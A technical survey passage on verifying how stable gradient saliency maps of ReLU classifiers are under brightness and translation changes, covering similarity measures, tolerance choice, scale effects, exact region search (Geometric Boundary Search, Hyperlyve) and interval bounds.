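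Signs are another source of disagreement. The maps $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$ point in opposite directions, but taking absolute values, as many heatmaps do, makes them identical. For this reason, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports rank correlation both with and without absolute values.

Even L1 and L2 distances can differ widely on an image. An MNIST map has 784 entries. If one entry changes by 0.3, both distances are 0.3. If all entries change by about 0.011, the L2 distance is still 0.3 but the L1 distance is 8.4. Under a limit on L2, a conspicuous change to one pixel therefore counts the same as a faint change across the whole map.

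Wicker and colleagues, whose bounds come from passing intervals through the network, can tell these cases apart because they give each feature its own limit $\delta_i$. For a set of inputs $T$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, they require

$$\max_{x\in T}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} - \min_{x\in T}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} \;\le\; \delta_i \quad\text{for every feature } i.$$

This limits the full width of the gradient's range, so a feature whose gradient can move by 0.1 in either direction from its original value needs a $\delta_i$ of 0.2. An engineer could set tight limits on a few features that matter, such as a loan applicant's age, and loose ones elsewhere. For an image, they would have to choose thousands of limits. Wicker and colleagues use a single threshold $\tau$ on the mean squared error when they certify that no attack succeeds. A larger $\tau$ makes it easier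 to certify that the map stays close to the original, but harder to certify that no attacker can bring it close to a chosen target.

*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the choice of similarity measure matters. The paper applies LIME to a text classifier. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. One medical example changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The similarity between the explanations before and after the change was 0.75 on a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the ranked word list, 0.90 on a weighted overlap measure, and 0.10 on a measure based on Kendall's rank distance. The paper's version of Kendall's distance counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, and only "heartburn"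 kept its place among the top six.

They then searched for altered texts whose explanations fell below a similarity threshold, using 50 texts for each combination of measure and threshold. On descriptions of medical symptoms, with a threshold of 50 percent, the search succeeded for every text under Kendall's measure, for 98 percent under plain overlap, and for 2 percent under weighted overlap. The threshold mattered almost as much. Under plain overlap, the success rate was 6 percent at a threshold of 30 percent and 100 percent at a threshold of 60 percent. Each measure also guided its own search, so these rates don't compare scores for the same pairs of explanations. Still, a reader who saw only one column of the results could conclude that LIME is very fragile or almost perfectly stable.

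Measures don't always disagree this much. Daroya and colleagues repeated their benchmark of image classifiers with Pearson correlation instead of SSIM and found similar results. The kind of change applied to the input can also matter. Crabbé and van der Schaar found only a weak correlation between their score for expected changes, such as shifts, and a standard measure of sensitivity to small noise, so a map that is steady under noise may not move correctly when the picture does.

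*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the expected absolute SSIM between two maps is lowest when one is random and uncorrelated with the other, and notes that the gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. A low SSIM between gradient maps can therefore come from fine speckle even if the same broad area stays highlighted.

A limit on distance can be converted into a guarantee about ranking. If two features differ by $g$ in the expected map, their order can reverse only if the actual map is at an L2 distance of at least $g/\sqrt{2}$. So when $g$ is the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th features, a tolerance δ below $g/\sqrt{2}$ guarantees that the top k stay the same. For the map $(1.00, 0.99)$, the limit is about 0.007. Neighboring scores in a ranking of fifty thousand pixels are usually much closer together than these two, so the guarantee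 would require an extremely small δ. Anani and colleagues avoid the conversion by certifying directly whether a pixel belongs to the top k.

### The scale problem

Any limit on an absolute distance also depends on the scale of the network's scores. Suppose we divide every class score by the same positive number $c$. The highest score stays the highest, so every label stays the same for every input. All gradients become $c$ times smaller, and so do the expected maps for brightness and translation. Hence

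$$\mathrm{ai}_{f/c}(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{ai}_f(x;\theta).$$

If the largest inconsistency over a range is 300, dividing the scores by 100 reduces it to 3. Dividing by a large enough number makes any network pass for any positive δ, even over a range that turns the picture black. This does lower the network's confidence. If the scores of two classes differ by 5, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 99.3 percent before dividing by 100 and 51.2 percent after. But neither attention robustness nor classification robustness takes these probabilities into account.

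Less deliberate choices have the same effect. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the gradient of the same network function is 255 times smaller. Attention inconsistency adds up the distances for all classes, so a tolerance of 3 allows an average of 0.3 per class in a network with ten classes but only 0.003 in one with a thousand.

In their timing experiments, Munakata and colleagues used δ = 3.0 for all 12 of their networks, which ranged from 100 to 14,824 neurons. They measured L2 distances between gradients without normalizing them. A second parameter, which they set to 0.2, determines how close an inconsistency must be to δ to count as near the boundary. They acknowledge in their preprint that there are "no clear criteria" for setting either parameter. If one of these networks passes more often than another, its maps may be steadier, or its gradients may just be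 smaller. Comparing two perturbations on the same network is safer, because rescaling the network's scores doesn't change which perturbation disrupts its maps more.

Researchers have found this problem in other measures of robustness. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) rescaled a network's parameters without changing its accuracy, and found that unnormalized robustness scores shifted substantially while a normalized score stayed steady. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about gradients: the scale of the scores can change the gradients' size without changing their spatial pattern. It therefore keeps only the signs of the gradient entries. The result does not depend on scale if one keeps the signs of a fixed percentage of the largest entries, but it does if one keeps those of all entries above an absolute threshold.

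A more common remedy is to scale the maps to length one before comparing them, as Mehrpanah and colleagues do. The L2 distance then gives the same information as cosine similarity. The definition by Munakata and colleagues allows normalization, although their experiments don't use it.

Normalization works badly when the gradient is near zero. The maps $(0.001, 0)$ and $(0, 0.001)$ both show that the score barely responds to either feature, and the distance between them is 0.0014. After normalization it is 1.41, the same as for any two maps at right angles. If the gradient is exactly zero, as it is when both neurons of the small network are off, it has no direction. *FRInGe* (2026) avoids division by zero by adding a small constant to the length. With a constant of 0.001, the distance falls to 0.71, but it again depends on the scale of the scores, because the constant does not scale with them.

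The same weakness appears in proofs. Wang and Kong convert a bound $T$ on the L2 change into a bound on the cosine distance,

$$1 - \cos \;\le\; 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{T^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2}},$$

where $m$ is the original map. If $m$ has length 5 and $T$ is 3, the cosine distance is at most 0.2. If $m$ has length 2, the bound does not apply, because a change of size 3 could reverse the map completely.

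Another change to the network defeats normalization without altering even the probabilities. Adding $1000(x_1 + x_2)$ to every class score of the two-neuron network preserves the differences between the scores, and therefore the labels and probabilities. But the two maps for the first class change from $(4, -2)$ and $(1, 1)$ to $(1004, 998)$ and $(1001, 1001)$, and the distance between the normalized maps falls from 1.17 to 0.003. An image classifier with ReLUs needs only one extra neuron per layer to carry the sum of the pixel values to the output. It could then pass any brightness test that uses normalized maps, because every map would be almost uniform.

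Taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores cancels the added term, and normalizing that gradient also removes the scale. Mehrpanah and colleagues use gradients of log-probabilities, which also cancel the added term, because these gradients fit their theory of training. A tolerance is comparable across networks only after such corrections, and someone still has to choose its value.

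### Retraining and noise as yardsticks

One could set δ to the amount by which maps differ between equally good networks. If two networks that differ only in their random starting point produce different maps for the same input, an engineer can't learn much about either network from a difference of that size.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) measured this variation in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. For each dataset, they trained 200 copies of a language model to classify texts, changing only the random seed, and kept a subset whose accuracy did not differ significantly. They scored each word with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network. They then correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others.

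The correlation was almost perfect when one class of sentences contained the name "John" and the other contained "James". In a second experiment, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The correlation for that class was about 0.7, even though the models still classified perfectly. The correlation also differed significantly between sorting scientific abstracts and separating news from opinion. A tolerance that is reasonable for one class can therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

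Sometimes retraining changes saliency maps so much that the variation gives no usable limit. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient saliency to select features from biological measurements of corals. When only the random seed changed, the selected features overlapped no more than chance would predict, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical selections. A simple statistical test selected identical features every time. The dataset is tiny, so this is an extreme case, but almost any map would pass a δ based on that variation. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also found large differences in feature importance between five networks that performed equally well, and much smaller differences when only the explanation method's random seed changed.

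The yardstick also depends on the training procedure and on any processing of the maps. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) found that blurring made the maps of networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet more similar, so a limit taken from blurred maps would be too strict for raw ones. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares changes in language models' internal activity with run-to-run noise, and warns against borrowing that noise level from a different training procedure. A matching yardstick requires training the same network several times, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

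Variation between separately trained networks is better suited to showing that a stricter δ is achievable than to justifying a loose one, because a deployed network is fixed. If its map changes with the lighting as much as maps usually change between such networks, this may be normal for the architecture, but it does not make the map a reliable guide.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a comparison with networks that have lost what they learned, for example because someone has randomized their weights. One computes the same statistic for the real network and for $B$ such null models, and then estimates how often chance alone does at least as well:

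$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that do at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

For attention inconsistency, a null model would do "at least as well" as the real network if its inconsistency were as low or lower. With 99 null models, the smallest possible $\hat p$ is 0.01. δ would then have a statistical meaning, as a level of inconsistency that random networks rarely reach. But a random network whose maps are nearly constant could have very low inconsistency, and beating random networks is a low standard for a safety-critical system.

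Harmless noise provides a baseline that takes less computation, because it needs only one network. *FRInGe* adds random noise of up to 0.02 to each input value, repeats this ten times, and records the largest change in the normalized map relative to the size of the noise. One could set δ slightly above the change that such noise causes, and treat only changes larger than δ under darkening or translation as meaningful.

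Setting the tolerance δ at the level of change caused by noise works when the noise comes from the measurement. Burger and colleagues attribute the near-total success of attacks under Kendall's measure to LIME's random sampling, which changes the explanation even without a meaningful change to the text. A tolerance below that level would flag differences unrelated to the input. For a plain gradient, which involves no sampling, the argument becomes circular because a less stable network's map changes more under noise, which gives it a larger δ. In the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, random noise displaced most of the top 1,000 pixels, so with a tolerance set at that level, changes just as large would count as stable.

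### Judgments of similarity and judgments about the classifier

In *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, Sriram and Conati (2023) noted that earlier tests of attribution methods did not specify when two maps are similar enough. They chose a threshold of 0.99 SSIM, based on a 2004 study in which people rated the similarity of low- and high-resolution images. On that study's scale, 0.99 and above is "excellent" similarity, 0.95 to 0.99 is "good", and anything below 0.5 is "bad".

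The threshold suits their purpose better than it suits verification. They randomize one layer of a network to detect whether the map reacts at all, so even a small drop below 0.99 counts. As a stability limit, the same number would reject maps that people rate as good matches. Those ratings are also of ordinary pictures, where a slight loss of sharpness matters, not of heatmaps. In a heatmap, the position of the bright area usually matters more.

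Evidence about heatmaps suggests that standard measures are a poor substitute for human judgment. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) collected human comparisons of maps that predict where people look in a picture. The best of ten measures agreed with the human choice 72.8 percent of the time and the worst 42.9 percent, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. These maps look much like maps of a classifier's sensitivity, but they show something different. Fitting δ to human judgments would require new ratings of sensitivity maps, and probably a new measure.

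However, similarity may not matter most to the user. The engineer in the husky example has to decide whether to accept the classifier, and two maps that look quite different may lead to the same decision. The most relevant δ would be the amount of change in the map at which the engineer's decision changes. One could find it by showing engineers pairs of maps with known inconsistencies and recording when their decisions differ, after allowing for how often the same person decides differently about the same map.

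*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a related question about written explanations. Its studies found that people rely less on a language model's wrong answers when they notice inconsistencies in its explanations. Changes in an explanation can therefore alter decisions. But the inconsistencies were contradictions within a text, and the studies did not look for the smallest one that affects reliance, so they give no value for δ.

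If the engineer's rule is explicit, one can calculate a tolerance without a user study. Suppose she accepts a classification only if at least 60 percent of the map lies on the animal. Take absolute values and rescale each map so that its entries sum to one. For the expected map $p$, the actual map $q$, and the outline $S$ of the animal in the changed image,

$$\lvert p(S) - q(S)\rvert \;\le\; \tfrac12 \lVert p - q\rVert_1,$$

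where $p(S)$ is the share of the map inside the outline. If the expected map has 75 percent of its total on the animal, an L1 tolerance of 0.30 guarantees that the actual map has at least 60 percent there. The number no longer depends on the scale of the scores, and it has a direct meaning for the decision. It does require an outline of the animal and a reason for choosing 60 percent. It also varies from image to image: if the expected map has only 61 percent on the animal, the tolerance shrinks to 0.02.

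## Can the gap be computed exactly?

The gap can be computed exactly for a small ReLU network and a change with one or two parameters. Once someone has chosen a tolerance δ, they still need to find the largest gap between the actual and the expected map over a continuous range of brightness levels or shifts. Munakata and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Geometric Boundary Search (GBS). A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each activation region, so a continuous range of images produces only a finite number of different maps, and one can compute the gap for each.

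### Searching parameters instead of pixels

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a network can divide this 784-dimensional space into far too many activation regions to list. But darkening an image by β moves it along a single path through that space. GBS therefore searches the space of perturbation parameters, which has one dimension for each kind of change.

The first step is to write the perturbation itself as ReLU layers and put them in front of the classifier. For a fixed original image $x^0$, darkening becomes

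$$g_i(\beta) = \max(0,\; x^0_i - \beta)$$

for each pixel $i$. The original pixel values are now constants inside the network, and β is its only input. To cut values off at both 0 and 1, Munakata and colleagues use the expression

$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - \max(0, z)\big),$$

which equals $z$ between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. This takes two neurons per pixel, which accounts for the 1,568 neurons they add in front of every MNIST network. They took the idea of such layers from *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against a Family of Semantic Perturbations*, which uses them to check labels under changes such as color shifts and lighting.

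The combined network takes the parameters θ and returns the class scores. Its activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off, in both the perturbation layers and the classifier. While the pattern is fixed, every neuron's input is a linear function of θ, so the condition for that neuron to stay on or off is a linear inequality. Together, these inequalities define the activation region, which is an interval for one parameter and a convex polygon for two. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that activation regions are convex for networks of any depth.

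### Why each region has a single map

The map is the gradient with respect to the pixels, but the regions now lie in the parameter space, so we have to show that the map is constant there too. Let $W_1, \dots, W_L$ be the weight matrices of the classifier's hidden layers and $w_j$ the output weights for class $j$. For each layer, let $D_l$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Multiplying out the layers gives

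$$\nabla f_j(x) = W_1^{\top} D_1\, W_2^{\top} D_2 \cdots W_L^{\top} D_L\, w_j.$$

The image appears on the right-hand side only through the matrices $D_l$. The pattern of the combined network includes the classifier's pattern, so all images in the same region have the same $D_l$ and the same gradient.

Munakata and colleagues reach this conclusion by an argument that doesn't work. Their proof computes the gradient for pixel $i$ by dividing the derivative of the score with respect to a parameter by the derivative of that pixel with respect to the same parameter. The chain rule doesn't allow this division, because a parameter usually changes many pixels at once and the score's derivative is a sum over all of them:

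$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta}.$$

The method divides by zero if a pixel has already reached zero. The error doesn't affect the results, because the algorithm correctly reads the gradient from the network's weights at one sample image. A small example in the appendix also uses the correct argument. It darkens the image $(1, 0.5, 0.1)$ and shows that both neurons of a small classifier stay active from a darkening of 0.5 onward, so the gradient is constant for the rest of the range.

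### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image with the pixels $(0.9, 0.5)$, darken it by β between 0 and 1, and let the classifier's score be

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

The label is "yes" as long as $f$ exceeds 0.3. If we treat the score for "no" as the constant 0.3, its gradient is zero, so it adds nothing to the gap. The combined network has four neurons, one for each darkened pixel and one for each term of $f$.

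The search starts at β = 0, where all four neurons are on. The image is $(0.9 - \beta,\, 0.5 - \beta)$, so the first term's input is $0.4 - 2\beta$, which reaches zero at β = 0.2. The second term's input stays at 0.4 because darkening lowers both pixels equally. The two pixel neurons would switch off at β = 0.5 and β = 0.9. The first region therefore ends at β = 0.2, where only the first term's neuron can switch. Switching it off and repeating the calculation gives the next region.

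| Darkening β | Score $f$ | Gradient | Gap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | $0.8 - 2\beta$ | $(2, 0)$ | 0 | yes |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | $0.4$ | $(1, -1)$ | 1.41 | yes |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | $0.9 - \beta$ | $(1, -1)$ | 1.41 | yes until 0.6, then no |
| 0.9 to 1 | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ | 2 | no |

The expected map under darkening is the original one, $(2, 0)$, so the gap in the second region is the length of $(-1, -1)$, or about 1.41. The matrix formula gives the same gradients. Dividing derivatives would give $(2, 2)$ in the first region and $(0, 0)$ in the second. In the first region, the score falls at a rate of 2 and each pixel at a rate of 1, so each ratio is 2.

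With a tolerance of 1, the map counts as stable only for β below 0.2, while the label stays the same until 0.6. Below 0.2, the classifier's score simplifies to $2x_1 - 1$, which ignores the second pixel. Above 0.2, the score is the difference between the two pixels, so between 0.2 and 0.6 the classifier gives the original label for a different reason.

With a tolerance of 1.5, the order is reversed, and the map counts as stable up to β = 0.9 although the label changes at 0.6. For a darkening of 0.7, a verifier of attention robustness would certify an image that the classifier now labels "no". The exact calculation gives the same gaps in both cases, so it can't make up for a badly chosen δ.

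The last row depends on a convention, because when both pixels are black, the input to the second term is exactly zero, where the ReLU has no derivative. Munakata and colleagues count a neuron as off unless its input is positive, which gives the gradient $(0, 0)$ and a gap of 2. Counting it as on would give $(1, -1)$ and a gap of 1.41, and the map would stay within the tolerance of 1.5 for every darkening up to 1. Bias terms make an input of exactly zero unlikely in a trained classifier. Clipping the pixels before they reach the classifier causes more of a problem, which we discuss below.

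### Maps that should stay and maps that should move

If the expected map is the original one, as with brightness changes, both maps are constant within a region, so one calculation gives the gap for the whole region. For a translation, the actual map is still constant within a region, but the expected map moves with θ, so GBS has to find the smallest and largest gap in the region.

The row of five pixels used earlier shows how this works. Its original map is $(0, 4, -2, 0, 0)$. Blending neighboring pixels to shift it to the right by a fraction $t$ of a pixel gives the expected map

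$$(0,\; 4 - 4t,\; -2 + 6t,\; -2t,\; 0).$$

Suppose one activation region covers the shifts from $t = 0.25$ to $t = 0.75$, and the actual map there is $(0, 2, 1, -1, 0)$, which is exactly right for a shift of half a pixel. The gap is then $7.48\,\lvert t - 0.5\rvert$. It is zero in the middle of the region and 1.87 at both ends, so for δ = 1 the region contains both stable and unstable shifts.

This gap is a convex function of $t$ because it is the distance between a fixed point and a point that moves along a straight line. A convex function on an interval has its maximum at an endpoint, and a standard optimizer reliably finds its minimum. When Munakata and colleagues combine translation with brightness or a patch, the region is a polygon, but the expected map depends only on the amount of translation, so checking the smallest and largest translation in the polygon is enough.

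No other constant map would do better in this example. The two expected maps at the ends are 3.74 apart, so any fixed map is at least 1.87 from one of them. For a constant map to stay within δ = 1 of the expected map throughout a region, the region could cover at most 0.27 of a pixel. If a ReLU network's map is to follow a moving picture closely, the picture must therefore pass through many small regions, and each one adds to the verifier's computation.

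The formal conditions in the paper are stricter than necessary. Munakata and colleagues require the processing step that turns a gradient into a map to be convex, which excludes scaling the map to length one. But the actual gradient is constant within each region, and the original gradient is constant throughout the search, so both can be scaled beforehand. The gap for a brightness change is then still a single number per region. In the two-pixel example, the scaled maps are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, and the gap is 0.77. A map of all zeros can't be scaled to length one, so it needs a separate rule.

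Scaling also works for translation if it comes before the move, as in the definition of attention inconsistency. The expected map is then still a straight-line blend of fixed vectors. Convexity would no longer be guaranteed if the blended map were scaled again, because its length varies with $t$.

For a brightness change, even the distance need not be convex. A verifier could use rank correlation or the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels, because it only compares two fixed maps in each region. The gradient of the difference between two class scores is also constant within a region, but gradients of log-probabilities are not, because they weight the class gradients by probabilities that change with the image. The method also doesn't cover SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, which combine gradients from several regions. Munakata and colleagues leave both for future work.

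### Following the outermost boundary

To find the neighbors of a region, GBS goes through all the neurons of the combined network. It skips neurons that can't switch anywhere in the parameter range. For each of the others, it solves a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints, to check whether the neuron's switching line touches the region. If the line does, GBS flips that neuron in the pattern and adds the new pattern to a queue, unless it has already found that pattern.

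Repeating this until the queue is empty visits every region. Munakata and colleagues use this full enumeration as their baseline. GBS saves time by concentrating on the outermost boundary of the stable area. It first moves outward along a line from the original image. When it reaches a region whose gap is close to δ, it starts following the boundary and stops expanding stable regions that aren't near the boundary.

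The first boundary GBS meets may belong to an enclave of unstable parameter values. In that case, GBS follows the enclave's edge until it eventually returns to the line at a point farther from the original image, then continues outward from there.

The search needs a second setting, $w_\delta$, to define "close to δ", because the gap usually jumps from one region to the next without ever equaling δ. In the two-pixel example with δ = 1 and $w_\delta = 0.2$, a gap counts as close if it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The gaps are 0 and 1.41, so the search never switches to following the boundary. According to the published pseudocode, it then explores every stable region it can reach and stops only at unstable ones. The verdicts are still correct, but the shortcut saves little work. With a larger $w_\delta$, the search would detect the jump, but it would also follow a wider band of regions. Munakata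 and colleagues found that 0.2 already made their search explore more than necessary.

The same traversal can verify labels. The difference between two class scores is linear within a region, so a linear program can find its smallest value, and the label is safe if the original class always scores higher than every other class. In one printed example, the label boundary shows that a thin patch combined with a moderate brightness change can cause an error. The map boundary shows that brightness disrupts the map more than the patch does, which suggests that combinations involving brightness are the greater risk for that network.

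According to the paper's theorem, GBS is "sound and conditionally complete". Its verdict is exact within each region it explores, but the completeness of the whole search is conditional. GBS is guaranteed to explore the outermost boundary if that boundary exists and separates the original image from the opposite corner of the parameter space. Otherwise, it may miss a boundary that should count as the outermost one. This could happen if the map fails only under strong brightness changes without a patch, because the unstable area might then fill one side corner without separating the original image from the opposite corner. Full enumeration doesn't depend on the shape of the boundary, but it takes longer.

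### Results for 60 problems per network size

Munakata and colleagues tested GBS on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in the same format. They took ten images from each dataset and combined the perturbations in three pairs: brightness with a patch, translation with a patch, and translation with brightness. This gave 60 problems for each of six network sizes. The four smallest are fully connected, with 2 to 16 layers, and the two largest are convolutional. Each problem had a limit of two hours on four processor threads with 30 GiB of memory.

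The 2022 preprint gives the outcomes for δ = 3.0:

| Neurons | Maps: robust | Not robust | Timed out | Out of memory | Labels: robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 35 | 11 | 0 | 16 | 44 |
| 200 | 19 | 27 | 14 | 0 | 17 | 43 |
| 400 | 30 | 13 | 17 | 0 | 14 | 46 |
| 800 | 28 | 3 | 28 | 1 | 17 | 43 |
| 2,028 | 15 | 4 | 33 | 8 | 16 | 44 |
| 14,824 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 4 | 0 |

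In the last row, the label search also ran out of memory on the remaining 56 problems. It settled every problem at sizes up to 2,028 neurons. The map search settled 49 of 60 at the smallest size, 31 at 800 neurons and 19 at 2,028.

One reason for the difference is that a stable map often takes more work to verify than an unstable one. GBS can skip much of the parameter space when it has a boundary to follow, but a map that is stable throughout may have no boundary, so GBS has to cover the whole space to verify it. Labels changed in most of the problems, which gave the label search a boundary to follow. Munakata and colleagues also report that the map search verified more problems as robust and generally explored more regions.

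At 800 neurons, 28 problems had robust maps but only 17 had robust labels, so at least 11 problems had a "stable" map and a changed label. At 400 neurons, at least 16 did. The worked example shows how this can happen. If δ is large compared with the gradients, the map passes even where the label has changed. Because the gradients were unscaled, the high counts of robust maps at these two sizes may reflect smaller gradients as much as steadier maps.

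In the figure of 11, "robust" means that every region the search *explored* was stable. The labels do change, since the label search found parameter values that change them, but the map search may never have entered the regions where this happens. According to the published pseudocode, the map search leaves out stable regions only after finding one with a gap within 0.2 of δ. If the gap stayed below 2.8 everywhere, "robust" therefore covers the whole range. The table doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

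A third search in the same table, for the boundary of the area where both label and map are stable, needs even more careful reading. Its count of robust problems is the same as the map search's at every size, including 28 at 800 neurons. If "robust" meant that both properties held over the whole range, that count could not exceed 17, the number of problems with robust labels. The count most likely includes only the map verdicts.

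GBS times out less often than full enumeration. For the two smallest sizes, full enumeration timed out on 25 and 34 of the 60 problems, while the map search timed out on 11 and 14. But Munakata and colleagues report that the median time still grew exponentially with the number of neurons for every version of the algorithm, and they conclude that exact search isn't yet practical for a network like VGG-16. Six sizes with different depths and architectures can't really distinguish exponential growth from a steep power law, particularly when a time limit cuts off the slowest runs. Either way, the search timed out on 56 of the 60 problems for the largest network they tried.

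The preprint also says that the tool doesn't support MaxPool, a common layer in image classifiers that keeps the largest value in each small window. The approach itself can still handle these networks if one replaces each MaxPool layer with ReLU neurons, using the identity $\max(a, b) = b + \max(0, a - b)$, but this makes the network larger. The smooth activation functions and softmax steps in most transformers are a more serious obstacle, because such networks have no regions with a constant gradient.

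### How many regions are there?

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a general upper limit of $2^N$ activation regions for a network with $N$ neurons. The 800-neuron classifiers have 2,368 neurons when the 1,568 perturbation neurons are included, and a limit of $2^{2368}$ is too large to be useful. Most activation patterns never occur, particularly in a space with only two dimensions. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar traversal, in which the amount of computation depends on how many of the network's switching boundaries pass through the searched area. A narrower range of brightness levels therefore takes less computation to verify.

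A more useful estimate comes from work on random networks, which Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, cite in their analysis. With $m$ neurons and $p$ input dimensions, the expected number of regions grows roughly as

$$\frac{m^p}{p!}.$$

For 2,368 neurons and two parameters, this is about 2.8 million. A third parameter would raise it to about 2.2 billion, which helps explain why exact methods handle only one or two kinds of change at a time. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because trained networks with clipped pixels can differ a lot from random ones.

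Running time depends on more than the number of regions. In the preprint's experiments, it correlated most strongly with the number of checks for whether a neuron's switching line touches a region. Most of these checks probably find that the line misses the region. Yarbrough and colleagues note that a region in an arrangement of flat boundaries has at most $2p$ sides on average (four for two parameters), but GBS may have to check hundreds or thousands of neurons to find them.

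### Faster enumeration since 2023

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct successor to GBS for saliency maps. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) surveys earlier work and lists several general algorithms that also start from one region and work through its neighbors. The fastest recent algorithm of this kind comes from control theory. Yarbrough and colleagues use it in their tool, Hyperlyve, to prove that a system such as a pendulum returns to rest, which requires checking a condition in every activation region of a ReLU network. Like GBS, Hyperlyve needs the constant gradient of each region.

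Hyperlyve divides the input space by the neurons of the first layer, then divides each resulting region by the neurons of the second layer, and so on. The subdivisions of one region don't depend on those of another, so many processor cores can work at once without a shared list of visited regions. The GBS tool was not fully parallel. Hyperlyve also finds all the sides of a region with one geometric calculation instead of checking every neuron separately.

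On a network with two inputs and seven layers, which is close to the setting of the saliency experiments, Hyperlyve listed 280,217 regions in 77.6 seconds on a 64-core processor. Two competing tools did not finish within the one-hour limit. The network has 1,064 neurons, for which the formula above gives about 566,000 regions, about twice the number listed. On a network with eight inputs, Hyperlyve listed 6.4 million regions in under 16 minutes.

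If Hyperlyve kept the speed of its first run, it could list 2.8 million regions in about 13 minutes. The 800-neuron problems, nearly half of which timed out, would then fit within a two-hour limit, and there would be no need to follow a boundary or account for enclaves. The largest network, with 16,392 neurons including the perturbation layers, would have about 134 million regions and take over ten hours. The actual time would probably be longer, since each region takes more computation in a larger network. Nobody has reported such a run for saliency maps.

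When several neurons share a boundary, Hyperlyve flips them all at once. Munakata and colleagues describe only single flips. The difference matters for MNIST images, which contain many pixels with equal values. Two pixels with the same gray value reach zero at exactly the same darkening, so their neurons have to switch together. Flipping just one of them gives a pattern in which one pixel is black and the other isn't, and no range of β has such a pattern. In the two-pixel example, the first pixel and the second term of the score also switch off together, at β = 0.9. One of the competing tools, which doesn't allow for many boundaries meeting at one point, returned incorrect results on some of the test networks.

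Even a complete list of regions is exact only up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Hyperlyve discards any candidate region that cannot fit a ball of a small threshold radius, so it could in principle miss a very thin region with a different map. The worst case also remains impractical for any algorithm of this kind. Yarbrough and colleagues note that even counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is at least NP-hard, and no fast general method is known for such problems.

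## How can the change be bounded when exact search is too slow?

When a network has too many activation regions to list, a verifier can compute an upper bound on the largest gap instead of finding its exact value. If this bound is below the tolerance δ, the map is stable over the whole range, but if it is above δ, the result is inconclusive. Researchers have bounded saliency maps mainly by tracking the possible range of every number in the computation or by limiting how sharply the score surface can bend.

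### Intervals forward and backward

Wicker and colleagues start with an interval for each input feature, then compute intervals for each neuron's input and output, layer by layer, up to the class scores. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of a neuron's input interval gives the two ends of its output interval.

A second, backward pass bounds the gradient, using the product of weight matrices and on-off factors given earlier. A neuron's factor is 1 if its input range lies entirely above zero and 0 if the range lies entirely below. If the range includes both signs, the factor could be either, so the method uses the whole interval from 0 to 1. Multiplying these factors by the weights, from the output back to the input, gives an interval for every entry of the map.

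We can show both passes on the two-pixel network from the exact search, whose score is $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1) + \max(0, x_1-x_2)$. Suppose we darken the image $(0.9, 0.5)$ by any β from 0 to 0.45. The first pixel then ranges from 0.45 to 0.9 and the second from 0.05 to 0.5. The first neuron's input lies in $[-0.5, 0.4]$ and the second's in $[-0.05, 0.85]$, so these bounds allow each neuron to be on or off. With factors $d_1$ and $d_2$ between 0 and 1, the gradient is $(d_1 + d_2,\; d_1 - d_2)$, and its entries lie in $[0, 2]$ and $[-1, 1]$.

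The verifier reaches a verdict by finding the point of this box that is farthest from the expected map. Here the expected map is $(2, 0)$ and the farthest points are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so the gap is at most $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. If an attacker instead wants the map to resemble a chosen target, the verifier finds the point of the box closest to that target. If even that point is too far away, no attack within the range can succeed.

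Wicker and colleagues call an explanation *δ-input-robust* if it meets the per-feature limits $\delta_i$ described earlier. They call it *δ-model-robust* if it meets those limits for a fixed input while each weight varies by up to a fraction γ of its own size. The second property protects against slight tampering with the network. For example, if every weight and bias of the two-pixel network can change by 2.5 percent, both neurons stay on for the undarkened image. The gradient's entries lie in roughly $[1.90, 2.10]$ and $[-0.10, 0.10]$, so the map moves by at most 0.14.

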